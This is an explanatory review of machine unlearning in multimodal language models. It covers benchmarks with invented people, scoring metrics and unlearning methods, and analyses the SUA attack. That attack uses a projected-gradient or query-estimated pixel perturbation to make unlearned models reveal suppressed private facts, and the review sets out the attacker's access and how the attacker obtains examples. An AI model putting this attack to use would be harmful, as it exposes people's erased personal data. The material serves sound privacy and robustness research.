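# Stealthy attacks on unlearning in multimodal language models, and whether the unlearning is genuine

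## What unlearning in a multimodal model is meant to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data or facts no longer affect it, without retraining it from scratch. A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Developers train such models on very large collections of web pages and pictures, which include the faces, employers and sometimes home addresses of private people. A model can memorise some of this and repeat it to anyone who asks. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have personal data erased, and unlearning is an attempt to honour such requests in a model already trained on the data.

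Whether unlearning succeeds is disputed. In *SUA* (Stealthy Unlearning Attack), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added one faint noise pattern to photos and got unlearned models to output part of the information that unlearning was supposed to remove. Judging that result requires knowing how an MLLM produces an answer, what researchers want it to forget, and how they measure forgetting.

### From a photo to an answer

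*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented person, Lena Forsberg, as a sample. In her profile, she is an environmental scientist who was born in Stockholm in 1988 and now lives in Oslo, with a salary of €62,000 and a cat named Saffron. A user might upload her portrait and ask where she lives.

MLLMs usually have three parts, which Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, list as an encoder, a projection layer and a pre-trained language model. The vision encoder divides the portrait into small patches and turns them into embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents an image or text internally. The projector converts these into embeddings of the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted portrait and the question as one sequence. For every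 token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next it computes a score, known as a logit, and it turns the scores into probabilities. It outputs one token, adds that token to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | image, question) = P(token 1 | image, question) × P(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

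If the model answers "Oslo", it does so because earlier training raised the probability of that word after this face and this question. Training spread the association over many weights that the model also uses for other people and other questions, so there is no separate record for Lena Forsberg that an engineer could find and delete.

A user can also reach the fact in several ways, by showing the portrait without a name, typing the name without a portrait, or supplying both. The model may link the face to the name and the name to the city. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* that a model may hold the same concept redundantly in its visual features, its language representations and the links between them, so information can leak through one route after an unlearning method has closed another.

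Experiments roughly support this. Liu and colleagues ran gradient ascent, which trains a model to get the unwanted examples wrong, once on portraits with text and once on text alone. Training with portraits lowered multiple-choice accuracy more than text-only training when the test question included a picture, but less when the question was text only. For free answers, text-only training lowered the scores more in both settings. Dontsov and colleagues compared how methods ranked in single-medium tests with how they ranked in a multimodal one, and found a correlation of about 0.7 for text and only 0.2 for images. They list just six methods in that comparison, which is too few to estimate a correlation well, but the result doesn't support assuming that a method proven on text will also work in a multimodal model.

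The clean way to remove Lena Forsberg would be to retrain the model without her data. Chen and colleagues consider this prohibitively costly to do for each deletion request when a model has billions of parameters. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) study the more realistic case in which requests arrive one after another. A provider would then have to pay for a full training run every time or make people wait for the next one.

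### What to forget and what to keep

Unlearning methods work with two collections of examples. The forget set holds what the model should unlearn, here the portraits, questions and answers about Lena Forsberg and anyone else who has asked for deletion. The retain set holds examples on which performance should stay as it was. Li and colleagues state the two aims as conditions on the unlearned model: it should show no knowledge of any item in the forget set, and it should keep its original behaviour on every item in the retain set. Zhang and colleagues write the same thing as a quantity for training to minimise:

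total loss = forgetting loss on the forget set + retention loss on the retain set

The first term is small when the model does badly on Lena Forsberg, the second when it still does well on everyone else.

Without the second term the task is trivial, since a model that outputs gibberish also stops revealing her address. Something close to this happened when Liu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, with 25 people in the forget set. The graded accuracy of its answers about those 25 fell from 6.78 to 3.38 out of 10, but the grade for people whose information it should have retained also fell, from 6.41 to 2.97.

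Researchers also disagree about how much information about a person unlearning should remove. Liu and colleagues want all of it gone, and assume that an outsider already knows the person's name. *Single Image Unlearning*, a method from 2024, targets only the visual recognition of a person or other concept. *MMUnlearner* (2025) has a similar aim, which Zhang and colleagues describe as forgetting visual patterns while retaining textual ones. Under this narrower aim, unlearning can succeed even if the model still tells a user who types "Lena Forsberg" that she lives in Oslo. Under Liu and colleagues' definition the same answer is a leak, so anyone claiming successful unlearning needs to specify what the method was meant to remove.

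### Two test beds with invented people

Much of the research uses profiles of invented people. This avoids exposing real people and lets researchers control when a model learns each fact. Researchers first train an ordinary MLLM further on all the profiles to produce the original model. They then apply an unlearning method meant to remove some of those profiles, which produces the unlearned model.

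For MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues took synthetic faces from the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a profile for each, with details such as birthplace, job, residence and medical conditions. The benchmark covers 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities, who are included to check that unlearning has not damaged what the model knew before. It has 20,754 questions, half with a picture and half in text only. The forget set contains 25, 50 or 75 of the invented people (5, 10 or 15 per cent). A separate test set shows the same people in new poses and rewords the questions, to catch methods that only break the link between one photo and one phrasing. *SIEVE* (2026) and Chen and colleagues still run their experiments on the benchmark.

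CLEAR extends TOFU, an earlier text-only set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. To give the authors faces, Dontsov and colleagues generated a pool of 2,000 synthetic portraits, matched them to the authors by age, gender and ethnicity, and used an image generator to place each face in different scenes. CLEAR has 3,770 captioned images, 4,000 text questions, and forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors. Other papers use only part of it. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), for example, tests forgetting on CLEAR only by asking for the name of the person in the image. CLEAR seems to be the less reliable of the two test beds. According to *MMUnlearner*, the visual features that models learn from it can be unstable, which makes the outcome of unlearning hard to predict.

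Results on invented profiles, however carefully they are built, may not transfer to real people, in either direction. The model in Liu and colleagues' experiments was trained on its 500 profiles in three extra passes, whereas a real person's details may have appeared in the original training data in many forms and places. Li and colleagues built their own benchmark from 127 well-known real entities, including people, films and buildings, arguing that a practical method must remove what a model has already learned well.

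### How the scores work

Suppose the reference answer to the question about the portrait is "She lives in Oslo, Norway."

In a multiple-choice test, the model receives several options and picks the one it assigns the highest probability. The score is the share of questions it gets right. Since guessing gets some questions right, a model that has forgotten a person should score at chance on questions about them, rather than zero.

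Fill-in-the-blank accuracy is stricter. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Lena Forsberg lives in [Blank]", and only an exact match with the profile counts. Liu and colleagues give the model only the name, while Zhang and colleagues show it the portrait instead. Although both tests are called fill-in-the-blank accuracy, they prompt the model for the fact in different ways, so their percentages are not comparable.

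For free-form answers, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "She lives in Oslo, Norway". If the model answers "She lives in Bergen, Norway", the shared series is "She lives in Norway", which is four of the five words on both sides, and the score is 0.8. If it answers "Oslo", the shared series is one word, which is all of the answer but a fifth of the reference, and the balanced score is 0.33. (Some papers report only the share of the reference, which gives 0.8 and 0.2.) BLEU counts how many of the model's words and short word sequences occur in the reference. The Bergen answer again scores well, matching on four of five single words and two of four pairs.

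So the wrong city scores higher than the right one on word overlap. This distorts averages over hundreds of answers less than the example suggests, and Chen and colleagues rated BLEU the most reliable overall in a comparison of thirteen scores. But neither measure can establish whether a particular fact has leaked.

Model-graded factuality is meant to fix the Bergen problem. GPT-4o receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and grades the model's answer for correctness, so "Oslo" should get a high mark and "Bergen" a low one. The scales also differ here. Liu and colleagues use 1 to 10 and Zhang and colleagues use 0 to 4, so a factuality score of 2 is near the bottom of one scale and in the middle of the other.

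### Three meanings of "genuine"

In the simplest sense, unlearning is genuine if the model no longer gives the answer. When asked about the portrait, it refuses, names the wrong city or outputs nonsense, and the scores above fall. Li and colleagues use a version of this standard. Their grader gives full marks only for a clear refusal and no marks for a confident wrong answer.

A more demanding standard compares the unlearned model with a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set. Unlearning is genuine by this standard if the two behave alike. When asked where Lena Forsberg lives, a retain-only model may well name a plausible city instead of refusing, and it will sometimes be right.

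The two standards can rank methods in opposite ways. Dontsov and colleagues combine ROUGE-L with two measures based on answer probabilities into one forget score. Their original model scored 0.35, the retain-only model 0.19, and the model unlearned with gradient ascent 0.00. That last score is the best possible if the standard is whether the model still answers, but it badly overshoots the retain-only model's score. The retain score was also 0.00, because the model had stopped answering properly about anyone.

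Comparison with a retain-only model requires training one, which is easy with a few hundred invented profiles. For facts that a model learned in its original training, this would mean the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so Li and colleagues gave up the comparison.

Under the last meaning, unlearning is genuine if no adversary with a stated level of access and effort can recover the answer. This comes closest to the distinction between removal, where the weights no longer contain the fact, and suppression, where they still contain it but the model does not normally state it. Ordinary questions are not enough to distinguish the two, because the model does not give the answer in either case.

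A model can pass the first standard and fail this one. On the fill-in-the-blank test with portraits, Zhang and colleagues' original model completed 56.00 per cent of the sentences correctly. After unlearning, it completed only 3.67 per cent, or about 22 of 600 test samples, and the deletion would have looked successful from that score alone. With the noise pattern added to the portraits, the same unlearned model got 20.67 per cent right, or about 124 samples. The recovery rate, the share of the score lost in unlearning that an attack restores, was roughly a third (17.00 of 52.33 points). The weights were the same in both tests, so either they still carried some of the facts or the noise itself was helping the model to guess.

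How much an attacker can do depends first on their level of access, and the field distinguishes three. An attacker with white-box access sees the weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does, and can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of an answer or train a private copy further. An attacker with grey-box access can send queries and sees only the output scores, called logits. An attacker with black-box access sees only the output text, like an ordinary user of a chat service. The 20.67 per cent result came from white-box access, while the grey-box version of the attack reached 7.83 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not fully address the black-box case.

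The attacker's effort must be stated just as precisely. It includes the number of queries, the amount of computation and what the attacker knows beforehand. In this experiment, the attacker prepared the noise using 600 other samples from the forget set, along with their correct answers. For attacks that train the model further, Chen and colleagues limit the number of examples, training steps, learning rate and trainable weights. A limit is necessary because an attacker without one could simply teach the model that Lena Forsberg lives in Oslo.

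## What unlearning methods change inside the model

Unlearning methods train the original model further, edit selected parts of it or intervene while it runs. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in text-only models, sorts these methods by what their designers intend. Gradient ascent and related methods are meant to remove a fact from the model, while refusal training, pruning and run-time steering are meant only to suppress it, by keeping it out of the answer. The survey concludes that in practice gradient ascent mostly suppresses the fact too. Much of the argument for this conclusion follows from the training objectives.

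### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which for a single example is −log P(answer | image, question). Suppose the original model gives the correct answer about Lena Forsberg's home a probability of 0.9. The loss is then about 0.1, using natural logarithms. Gradient ascent trains in the opposite direction and raises the loss on the forget set. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Since training software minimises by convention, the method minimises the prediction loss with its sign reversed:

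gradient ascent loss = average of log P(answer | image, question) over the forget set

Gradient difference adds the prediction loss on the retain set with its normal sign:

gradient difference loss = average of log P over the forget set − λ × average of log P over the retain set

The number λ sets the weight of the retain term. A common variant replaces this term with a penalty on drift from the original model's output probabilities on the retain set.

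*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) classes both methods as full-parameter fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the vision encoder and the language model. Only the retain term protects what the model is meant to keep.

The gradient ascent loss has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of an answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.01, even though the model stopped giving the answer long before. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) blame this lack of a limit for the collapse into gibberish gradient ascent often causes. They show for a simple classifier that each step moves the model by about the same amount even after it has unlearned the example, so its distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps. When they used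 gradient ascent to unlearn 1 per cent of the TOFU authors, the model came closest to one trained only on the data to be kept at the sixth step, then deteriorated sharply.

The loss also applies equally to every word of an answer, so in "She lives in Oslo, Norway", gradient ascent makes "She lives in" less likely along with "Oslo". Ren and colleagues cite work in which models retained more general ability when the retain set contained sentences structured like those in the forget set, presumably because the retain term restores the shared phrasing. They take this as a sign that gradient ascent raises the model's error whenever forget-set material appears in the prompt, rather than targeting the fact behind the answer.

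### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse. It derives from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and r the probability that it gave before unlearning. For one example,

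NPO loss = (2/b) × log(1 + (p/r)^b)

where b is a positive number chosen by the developer. As p approaches zero the loss also approaches zero and can go no lower. Each training step points in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but NPO multiplies it by an adaptive weight:

weight = 2p^b / (p^b + r^b)

At the start p equals r, so NPO's weight is 1 and it takes the same step as gradient ascent, whose weight is always 1. If b is 0.1 and the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, 0.01^0.1 is about 0.63, so NPO's weight is 2 × 0.63 / 1.63, or about 0.77. The weight would drop to 0.1 only when the probability had fallen to about one six-trillionth of its starting value. With b at 1, the weight would already be 0.02 when the probability had fallen to a hundredth. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as b approaches zero, so how gently NPO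 works depends on b.

The model may also still give the same answer after a hundredfold drop in p, because p is the probability of the whole answer. In a ten-token answer, p falls a hundredfold if each token's probability falls to 63 per cent of what it was. A token that had a probability of 0.95 would then have 0.60 and would still be the most likely choice.

In the simple classifier, NPO's distance from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues unlearned 10 per cent of the authors in TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass a statistical comparison with a retain-only model while keeping much of the model's general ability. The unlearned model tended to answer in the expected form with the wrong details, as a model never trained on those authors might. But the comparison covers only outputs, and the researchers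 left adversarial prompts to future work.

Multimodal experiments use different forms of NPO. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes an NPO baseline that relies on a model trained only on the retain set. If that model supplies r, then p starts well above r for the facts to be forgotten, so the weight starts above 1 and falls to 1 when the two models agree. Results labelled "NPO" in two papers can therefore come from rather different training.

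### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training gives the model a new answer to learn. It keeps the forget-set questions, replaces each correct answer with "I don't know" or something similar, and trains in the ordinary direction:

refusal loss = −average of log P("I don't know" | image, question) over the forget set

Other versions use an invented answer such as "Bergen". Training is more stable than with gradient ascent because it uses an ordinary loss, but refusals can spread to unrelated questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that models trained this way also answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

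The correct answer does not appear in the formula. Making the refusal more likely still makes "Oslo" less likely after this question, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. But the loss is the same whether "Oslo" ranks first or last among the remaining answers, which helps explain why a refusal-trained model may still pick the right city from a list. Refusal training through DPO, by contrast, directly lowers the probability of "Oslo", because it uses the refusal as the preferred answer and the correct answer as the rejected one.

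### Why a changed output is enough

Gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training all compute their loss from output probabilities on a fixed set of prompts. An unlearned model could have lost the association between Lena Forsberg and Oslo, or it could still have the association but with a late layer that lowers the score of "Oslo" whenever her face and a question about her home appear together. If both versions give the same outputs on every training prompt, they have the same loss, so training doesn't favor the one without the association. Training follows whatever change lowers the loss fastest, which may be a small adjustment close to the output.

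LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources, freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on that alters the model's internal representations. Removing the add-on restores the original model. Ren and colleagues point out that LoRA cannot erase anything the frozen weights contain, whichever loss a developer uses.

When training does change the main weights, the argument shows only that suppression is possible. To find out whether it happens, researchers have to look inside unlearned models, and the most direct studies that do this use text-only models.

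### Evidence from inside text-only models

Language models of this kind alternate between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's representation separately. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, treat the MLP as a memory whose output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = coefficient 1 × value vector 1 + coefficient 2 × value vector 2 + …

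The value vectors are part of the weights and, on this view, hold the facts. The model computes the coefficients for each prompt, and they determine which facts it retrieves and how strongly. Unlearning could therefore alter the value vectors, which would come close to removing the facts, or alter the coefficients, which would only change retrieval.

To find out which components are responsible for the unlearning, Hong and colleagues unlearned ten well-known concepts in each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using gradient difference and DPO. They restored components from the original model in groups of five neighbouring layers and measured how far the output scores returned to their original values, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). Restoring the value vectors gave less than 0.001, whichever layers they chose. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers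 gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave over 0.9.

The result for the value vectors is more informative. If restoring the original vectors changes almost nothing, then changes to them cannot explain why the model stopped giving the answers, and any facts they held are probably still there. The recovery through coefficients is harder to interpret, because the late coefficients come from the original model processing the same question, after it has already retrieved much of the answer. Transplanting them may therefore add the answer to the unlearned model rather than recover it. The experiment also depends on the assumption that facts are stored mainly in the value vectors.

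Hong and colleagues compared answers before and after training with four fine-tuning methods, including NPO. They found that answers to unrelated questions changed along with answers about the target concepts, which also fits the idea that fine-tuning changes retrieval in general.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, test how much of a fact remains in an unlearned model's hidden states, the embeddings that pass from layer to layer. They give the original model a forget-set question and record the log-probability of the correct answer. They then replace its hidden states at one layer with those of a control, a retain-only model that never trained on the forget set, and measure how far the log-probability drops. They repeat this with the unlearned model's hidden states. If the fact is gone from those states, the drop should be about as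 large as with the retain-only model. In one example, where the correct answer was "historical fiction", the drops at the final layer were 1.71 with the retain-only model and 0.44 with a model trained with DPO to refuse, so by this measure the layer had lost only about a quarter of the fact. Averaging such ratios over layers and questions gives an erasure depth between 0 (intact) and 1 (erased to the level of the retain-only model).

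When Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, had to forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors, the average depth was 0.251 for plain refusal training, 0.515 for gradient difference, 0.619 for NPO and 0.686 for refusal training through DPO. All four fell below 0.77, the value that Lee and colleagues found best separated models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not. AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, reached 0.816. Refusal training probably scored higher with DPO because only that version explicitly lowers the probability of the correct answer.

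Depth also varies widely between types of question, which an average doesn't show. In one model, after plain refusal training, the depth was 0.624 for yes/no questions and below 0.05 for names, titles and other details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial when the correct answer is "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a book title, so for titles, training changes little beyond the output.

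These scores do not necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, whose results suggest that almost nothing is erased, because the two studies measure different things. The scores are based on hidden states, which the model computes for each prompt, while Hong and colleagues examined value vectors, which are part of the model's weights. If unlearning blocked retrieval in an early layer, the later hidden states would lack the fact and the depth would be high, even if the value vectors were unchanged. A low depth is therefore good evidence that a fact survives, but a high depth does not prove that it has been removed from the weights. Because the scale stops at 1, a badly damaged model can also receive the maximum score.

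Ren and colleagues describe a third kind of evidence, from experiments that compared internal representations of three groups of invented TOFU authors, which were those to be forgotten, those to be retained and those the model had never seen. After unlearning based on gradient ascent, the representations of retained and unseen authors were still close together, while those of forgotten authors formed a cluster far away. A model that had truly lost the forgotten authors should have no basis for distinguishing them from unseen ones. The unlearned models apparently still detected the forgotten authors, and detecting them triggered poor answers. Placing a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question also made the model's answer to the ordinary one worse.

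The language model inside an MLLM is of the same general type as the models in these experiments, and developers train it with the same losses, so unlearning probably affects the route from the name "Lena Forsberg" to "Oslo" in a similar way. The route from her face to her name also runs through the vision encoder and the projector, which none of these experiments examined. Unlearning might damage that part of the route thoroughly or only shift it slightly.

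The nearest multimodal evidence comes from Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), who mapped how much forget-set knowledge remained in each layer of an MLLM's language model after unlearning methods that used only questions with pictures. They found little remaining knowledge when the input included pictures but more when it was text alone, and concluded that different kinds of input activate different neurons. Their answer scores fit this pattern, since models unlearned with either NPO or gradient difference forgot more in the multimodal tests than in the text-only ones. The maps are weaker evidence than transplants because they are based only on observing a model's internal state. In Lee and colleagues' text-only comparison, a purely observational measure of similarity between representations scored 0.65 at distinguishing models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not, while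 their transplant measure scored 0.97 (guessing would score 0.5).

### Editing selected parts of a multimodal model

If a fact is stored in particular weights, it should be possible to change only those. Several methods designed for MLLMs take this approach, and they differ in which parts of the model they search for the weights.

*MMUnlearner* still trains with gradients but updates only some of the weights. It selects them with a saliency map, which scores each weight by how much the relevant outputs depend on it. The method updates weights that matter for recognising the target but shields any that are also important for retained concepts or textual knowledge. The language model therefore keeps, by design, what it associates with Lena Forsberg's name, and it may also keep the visual link if that runs partly through shielded weights.

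Liu, Dou and colleagues' own method, MANU, removes neurons instead of retraining them. It runs forget-set and retain-set questions through the model, with and without pictures, and records how strongly each neuron in the MLP layers of the vision and language parts responds. From these records it calculates four measures of importance: how much the average response differs between the two kinds of input, how much the frequency of strong responses differs, how widely the responses vary, and how much their overall strength differs. MANU adds the four together for each set and takes a ratio:

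pruning score = importance on the forget set / importance on the retain set

MANU scores neurons, then sets the weights of the highest-scoring ones to zero. Lin and colleagues list it among methods that don't change the weights, but by Liu, Dou and colleagues' definition the pruned weights are gone from the model file. On MLLMU-Bench, MANU reduced performance on the forget set more evenly across picture and text questions than the fine-tuning methods did. Gradient ascent sometimes reduced forget-set performance further, but it also did more damage to performance on everything else.

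MANU's weak point is how it chooses neurons. Three of its four measures are zero for a neuron that responds equally strongly and equally often to questions with and without pictures. A neuron that represents Lena Forsberg both by face and by name might respond this way, so MANU could miss it unless its responses varied a great deal. If the model holds a fact in several places, pruning also has to find every copy.

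HFRU, the method in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), changes only the vision encoder. Lin and colleagues first train the encoder on forget-set pictures with wrong labels. In a second, reinforcement stage, the model produces several answers to each question, and training penalises those that contain keywords for the target. Training on wrong labels alone made the model describe things that were not in the picture, and the reinforcement stage almost eliminated these errors. Lin and colleagues observe that methods that change only the vision encoder tend to do better than full fine-tuning on yes/no questions, such as whether an object is in the picture.

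HFRU might stop the model from recognising Lena Forsberg's portrait. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so a user who types her name can still retrieve anything the model associates with it. On the visual side, the penalty applies to words in the answer, so training again rewards changed output. The encoder may still register her features in a form that no longer leads to her name.

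All three methods assume that what the model should forget can be located. Ren and colleagues cite a controlled study of text-only models in which updating random regions worked as well as updating those chosen by a localisation method. A good forgetting score therefore does not show that a method has found the weights that store the fact.

### Steering the model while it runs

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, leave every weight as it is and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering. They first collect two groups of inputs. One pairs ordinary pictures with harmful requests that the model refuses. The other pairs deliberately altered pictures with harmful requests reworded to get past its safety training, so that it complies. Subtracting the average activation of the second group from that of the first gives an "erasure direction" that points towards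 refusal. During use, MLLMEraser changes the activation h at selected layers:

new activation = h + λ × f(h)

Here λ sets the steering strength, and f determines whether to steer. Ding and colleagues make f a matrix multiplication, fitted so that its result is close to the erasure direction for forget-set prompts and zero for retain-set prompts. The model should then refuse a question about Lena Forsberg but answer questions about other people almost as before.

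The erasure direction comes from general refusal behaviour and contains no information about her. Only f distinguishes her from other people, and her address stays in the weights. Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage because the operator can apply the method quickly and undo it at will. But anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the steering. A user of a hosted service cannot switch the steering off, so protection there depends on whether f detects a forget-set question from the activation it produces. Ding and colleagues fitted f to a sample of prompts, and a picture altered to shift that activation might get past f.

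## One noise pattern that brings back unlearned answers

Gradient difference and NPO train an MLLM to respond badly to particular pictures and questions. If the facts are still in the weights, a slightly different picture might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues left the unlearned model as it was and looked for a universal perturbation that would do this, meaning one small pattern of pixel changes that they could add to any portrait. They first released the work in June 2025 under the title *Does Multimodal Large Language Model Truly Unlearn?* and concluded that it does not.

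### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker has portraits of people in the forget set and wants private facts about them. To find the pattern, the attacker also needs some unlearned examples whose answers they already know, each consisting of a portrait, a question and the correct reply. For example, someone who knows that Lena Forsberg lives in Oslo could use her portrait to find the pattern, then add it to a stranger's portrait.

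Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways an attacker could get such examples. The data may once have been public, or an insider may have leaked it. Against a hosted model, the attacker could use membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data, and then ask the provider to unlearn the examples it identifies. The attacker might find it even easier to request deletion of their own data, which also produces a few unlearned examples whose answers they know.

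They also mention an attacker who carries out the unlearning and therefore has the forget set. This describes a researcher or an auditor better than a thief, because anyone who carries out the unlearning also has the original model and could query it directly.

### How the search works

Let δ stand for the pattern, with one number for each red, green and blue value of each pixel. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

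answer loss = sum over the attacker's examples of −log P(answer | image + δ, question)

on the condition that no number in δ is larger than 12/255 in either direction. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 12 steps, or just under 5 per cent of the range. Zhang and colleagues describe the altered portraits as almost identical to the clean ones. Their full objective has two further terms, which help the pattern evade filters and detectors.

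This is the same prediction loss that gradient difference raises by changing the weights. SUA lowers it by changing the pixels.

The search method is projected gradient descent. The attacker adds the current pattern to the portraits, runs the model and computes the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates in training how each weight affects the loss, can do the same for each colour value in the input. It works back from the answer through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder, and returns a gradient, which contains one slope for every number in δ. The attacker then updates the pattern:

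new δ = clip(δ − s × gradient)

Here, s is a small step size. The clip operation is the "projection" in the method's name, and it sets any number past the limit back to the limit. For example, if one green value in the pattern is at +11 and the update would raise it by 3 to +14, clipping sets it to the limit of +12. The attacker repeats the cycle until the loss stops falling.

The loss is a sum over all examples, so the gradient is too. If a pixel change helps with one portrait but hurts with others, its effects on the gradient largely cancel out. With many examples, the search therefore favours changes that make the correct answer more likely for many people at once, even though their correct answers differ.

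### Searching with output scores only

Backpropagation requires the weights. For the grey-box version, Zhang and colleagues estimate the gradient by trial. The attacker picks a random direction u, which is a random pattern of the same size as δ, and measures the loss twice, once a small distance β along u and once the same distance the other way:

estimated gradient = [loss(δ + βu) − loss(δ − βu)] / 2β × u

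If β is 0.01 and the two losses are 3.02 and 3.00, the slope along u is 0.02 / 0.02, or 1. The loss rises along u, so the attacker moves the pattern slightly in the opposite direction and tries another u.

Each pair of measurements gives the slope in only one direction. A 336 by 336 pixel image has 338,688 colour values, so a single estimate approximates the full gradient very roughly, and the attacker needs many estimates. The attacker also needs the model's scores for the words of the correct answer, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

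Chen and colleagues include SUA in their suite of robustness tests and ask that reports of any grey-box version give its estimator and number of queries. Zhang and colleagues describe the estimator but don't give the number of queries, so it is hard to judge what the attack would cost against a hosted model.

### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, on the forget and retain sets together, then applied gradient difference or NPO. The forget and retain sets had 1,200 samples each on MLLMU-Bench and 1,000 each on CLEAR. For both benchmarks, they used half of the forget set to find the noise pattern and the other half to test it.

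Zhang and colleagues used LoRA add-ons but don't make clear how they combined the training and unlearning stages, which affects what their results can prove. If they merged the invented profiles into the main weights and then unlearned with a fresh add-on, the frozen weights still carried every fact. Unlearning could then only suppress the facts, and the experiment tested only whether an attacker could reach them through the picture. If the same add-on first learned the profiles and then unlearned them, removal was at least possible.

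For comparison, the researchers tried four attacks that involve no search. They added random noise to the portraits, reworded the question six times, drew six random samples of the model's answer, and used FigStep, which puts an instruction into the image as visible text. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model and attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient difference | LLaVA-1.5-7B, NPO | Idefics2-8B |
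|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 56.00 | 56.00 | – |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 3.67 | 7.33 | 5.33 |
| Random noise | 4.33 | 9.67 | 6.17 |
| Best of six sampled answers | 4.17 | 7.83 | 6.33 |
| Best of six rewordings | 4.67 | 8.67 | 6.83 |
| Text drawn into the image | 5.83 | 11.17 | 9.17 |
| SUA, grey-box | 7.83 | 12.83 | 8.50 |
| SUA, white-box | 20.67 | 22.23 | 23.50 |

For models unlearned with gradient difference, the recovery rate was about 32 per cent with white-box SUA and 8 per cent with grey-box SUA. The best of the four simpler attacks, drawing text into the image, recovered about 4 per cent.

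The results for NPO are similar, with recovery rates of 31 per cent for white-box SUA and 11 per cent for grey-box SUA. This assumes the same original model, since Zhang and colleagues don't repeat its score for NPO. (The 22.23 per cent must be a small error, because 133 correct answers out of 600 would be 22.17 per cent and 134 would be 22.33.) They give no score for the original Idefics2 model, so its recovery rate can't be calculated, but the white-box pattern again raised accuracy greatly.

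After unlearning with gradient difference, the white-box noise raised the number of correct answers from 22 to 124 out of 600, an increase far too large to be chance. The grey-box attack was much less impressive, with 47 correct answers against 35 for FigStep, which draws text into the image. On Idefics2 it did slightly worse than FigStep, with 51 against 55. FigStep needs neither output scores nor examples with known answers, so an attacker without the weights would gain little from SUA on this test.

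The comparison favours the other attacks in one respect and SUA in another. For the sampled answers and the rewordings, Zhang and colleagues counted the best of six attempts, which overstates those attacks' success because a real attacker would not know which of the six was right. Random noise, however, was probably too weak a control, since its standard deviation was 4 steps out of 255, while SUA could change every value by up to 12. Noise as strong as the optimised pattern would have better tested whether the search matters. Still, with gradient difference, random noise gained only four correct answers and SUA gained 102, so the difference in strength is unlikely to explain the gap.

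### How the recovery rate depends on the score

Zhang and colleagues had no fill-in-the-blank test on CLEAR. On their factuality scale of 0 to 4, the original model scored 3.22, and the model unlearned with gradient difference scored 0.40. White-box SUA raised this to 1.72, grey-box SUA to 1.07, and text drawn into the image to 0.70. SUA thus recovered 47 per cent of the lost score in the white-box setting and 24 per cent in the grey-box setting, noticeably more than on the fill-in-the-blank test in MLLMU-Bench.

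The difference is partly due to the type of score. On MLLMU-Bench with gradient difference, white-box SUA restored 32 per cent of the lost fill-in-the-blank accuracy but 72 per cent of the lost factuality. The factuality score rose from 0.56 to 2.05, compared with 2.62 for the original model. Unlike fill-in-the-blank accuracy, the factuality score allows partial credit. An incoherent answer gets 0, but a coherent one with major errors can get 1, so some of the rise may come from answers that are coherent but wrong.

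With NPO, the gap is widest for ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score. It rose from 0.1238 to 0.4401 under white-box SUA, compared with 0.4762 for the original model. The pattern therefore restored 90 per cent of the lost overlap but only 31 per cent of the lost fill-in-the-blank accuracy. The two scores come from different tasks, but together they suggest the model went back to phrasing its answers almost as it did before unlearning, while still getting many details wrong. Reporting only the word-overlap score would therefore overstate how much private information leaked.

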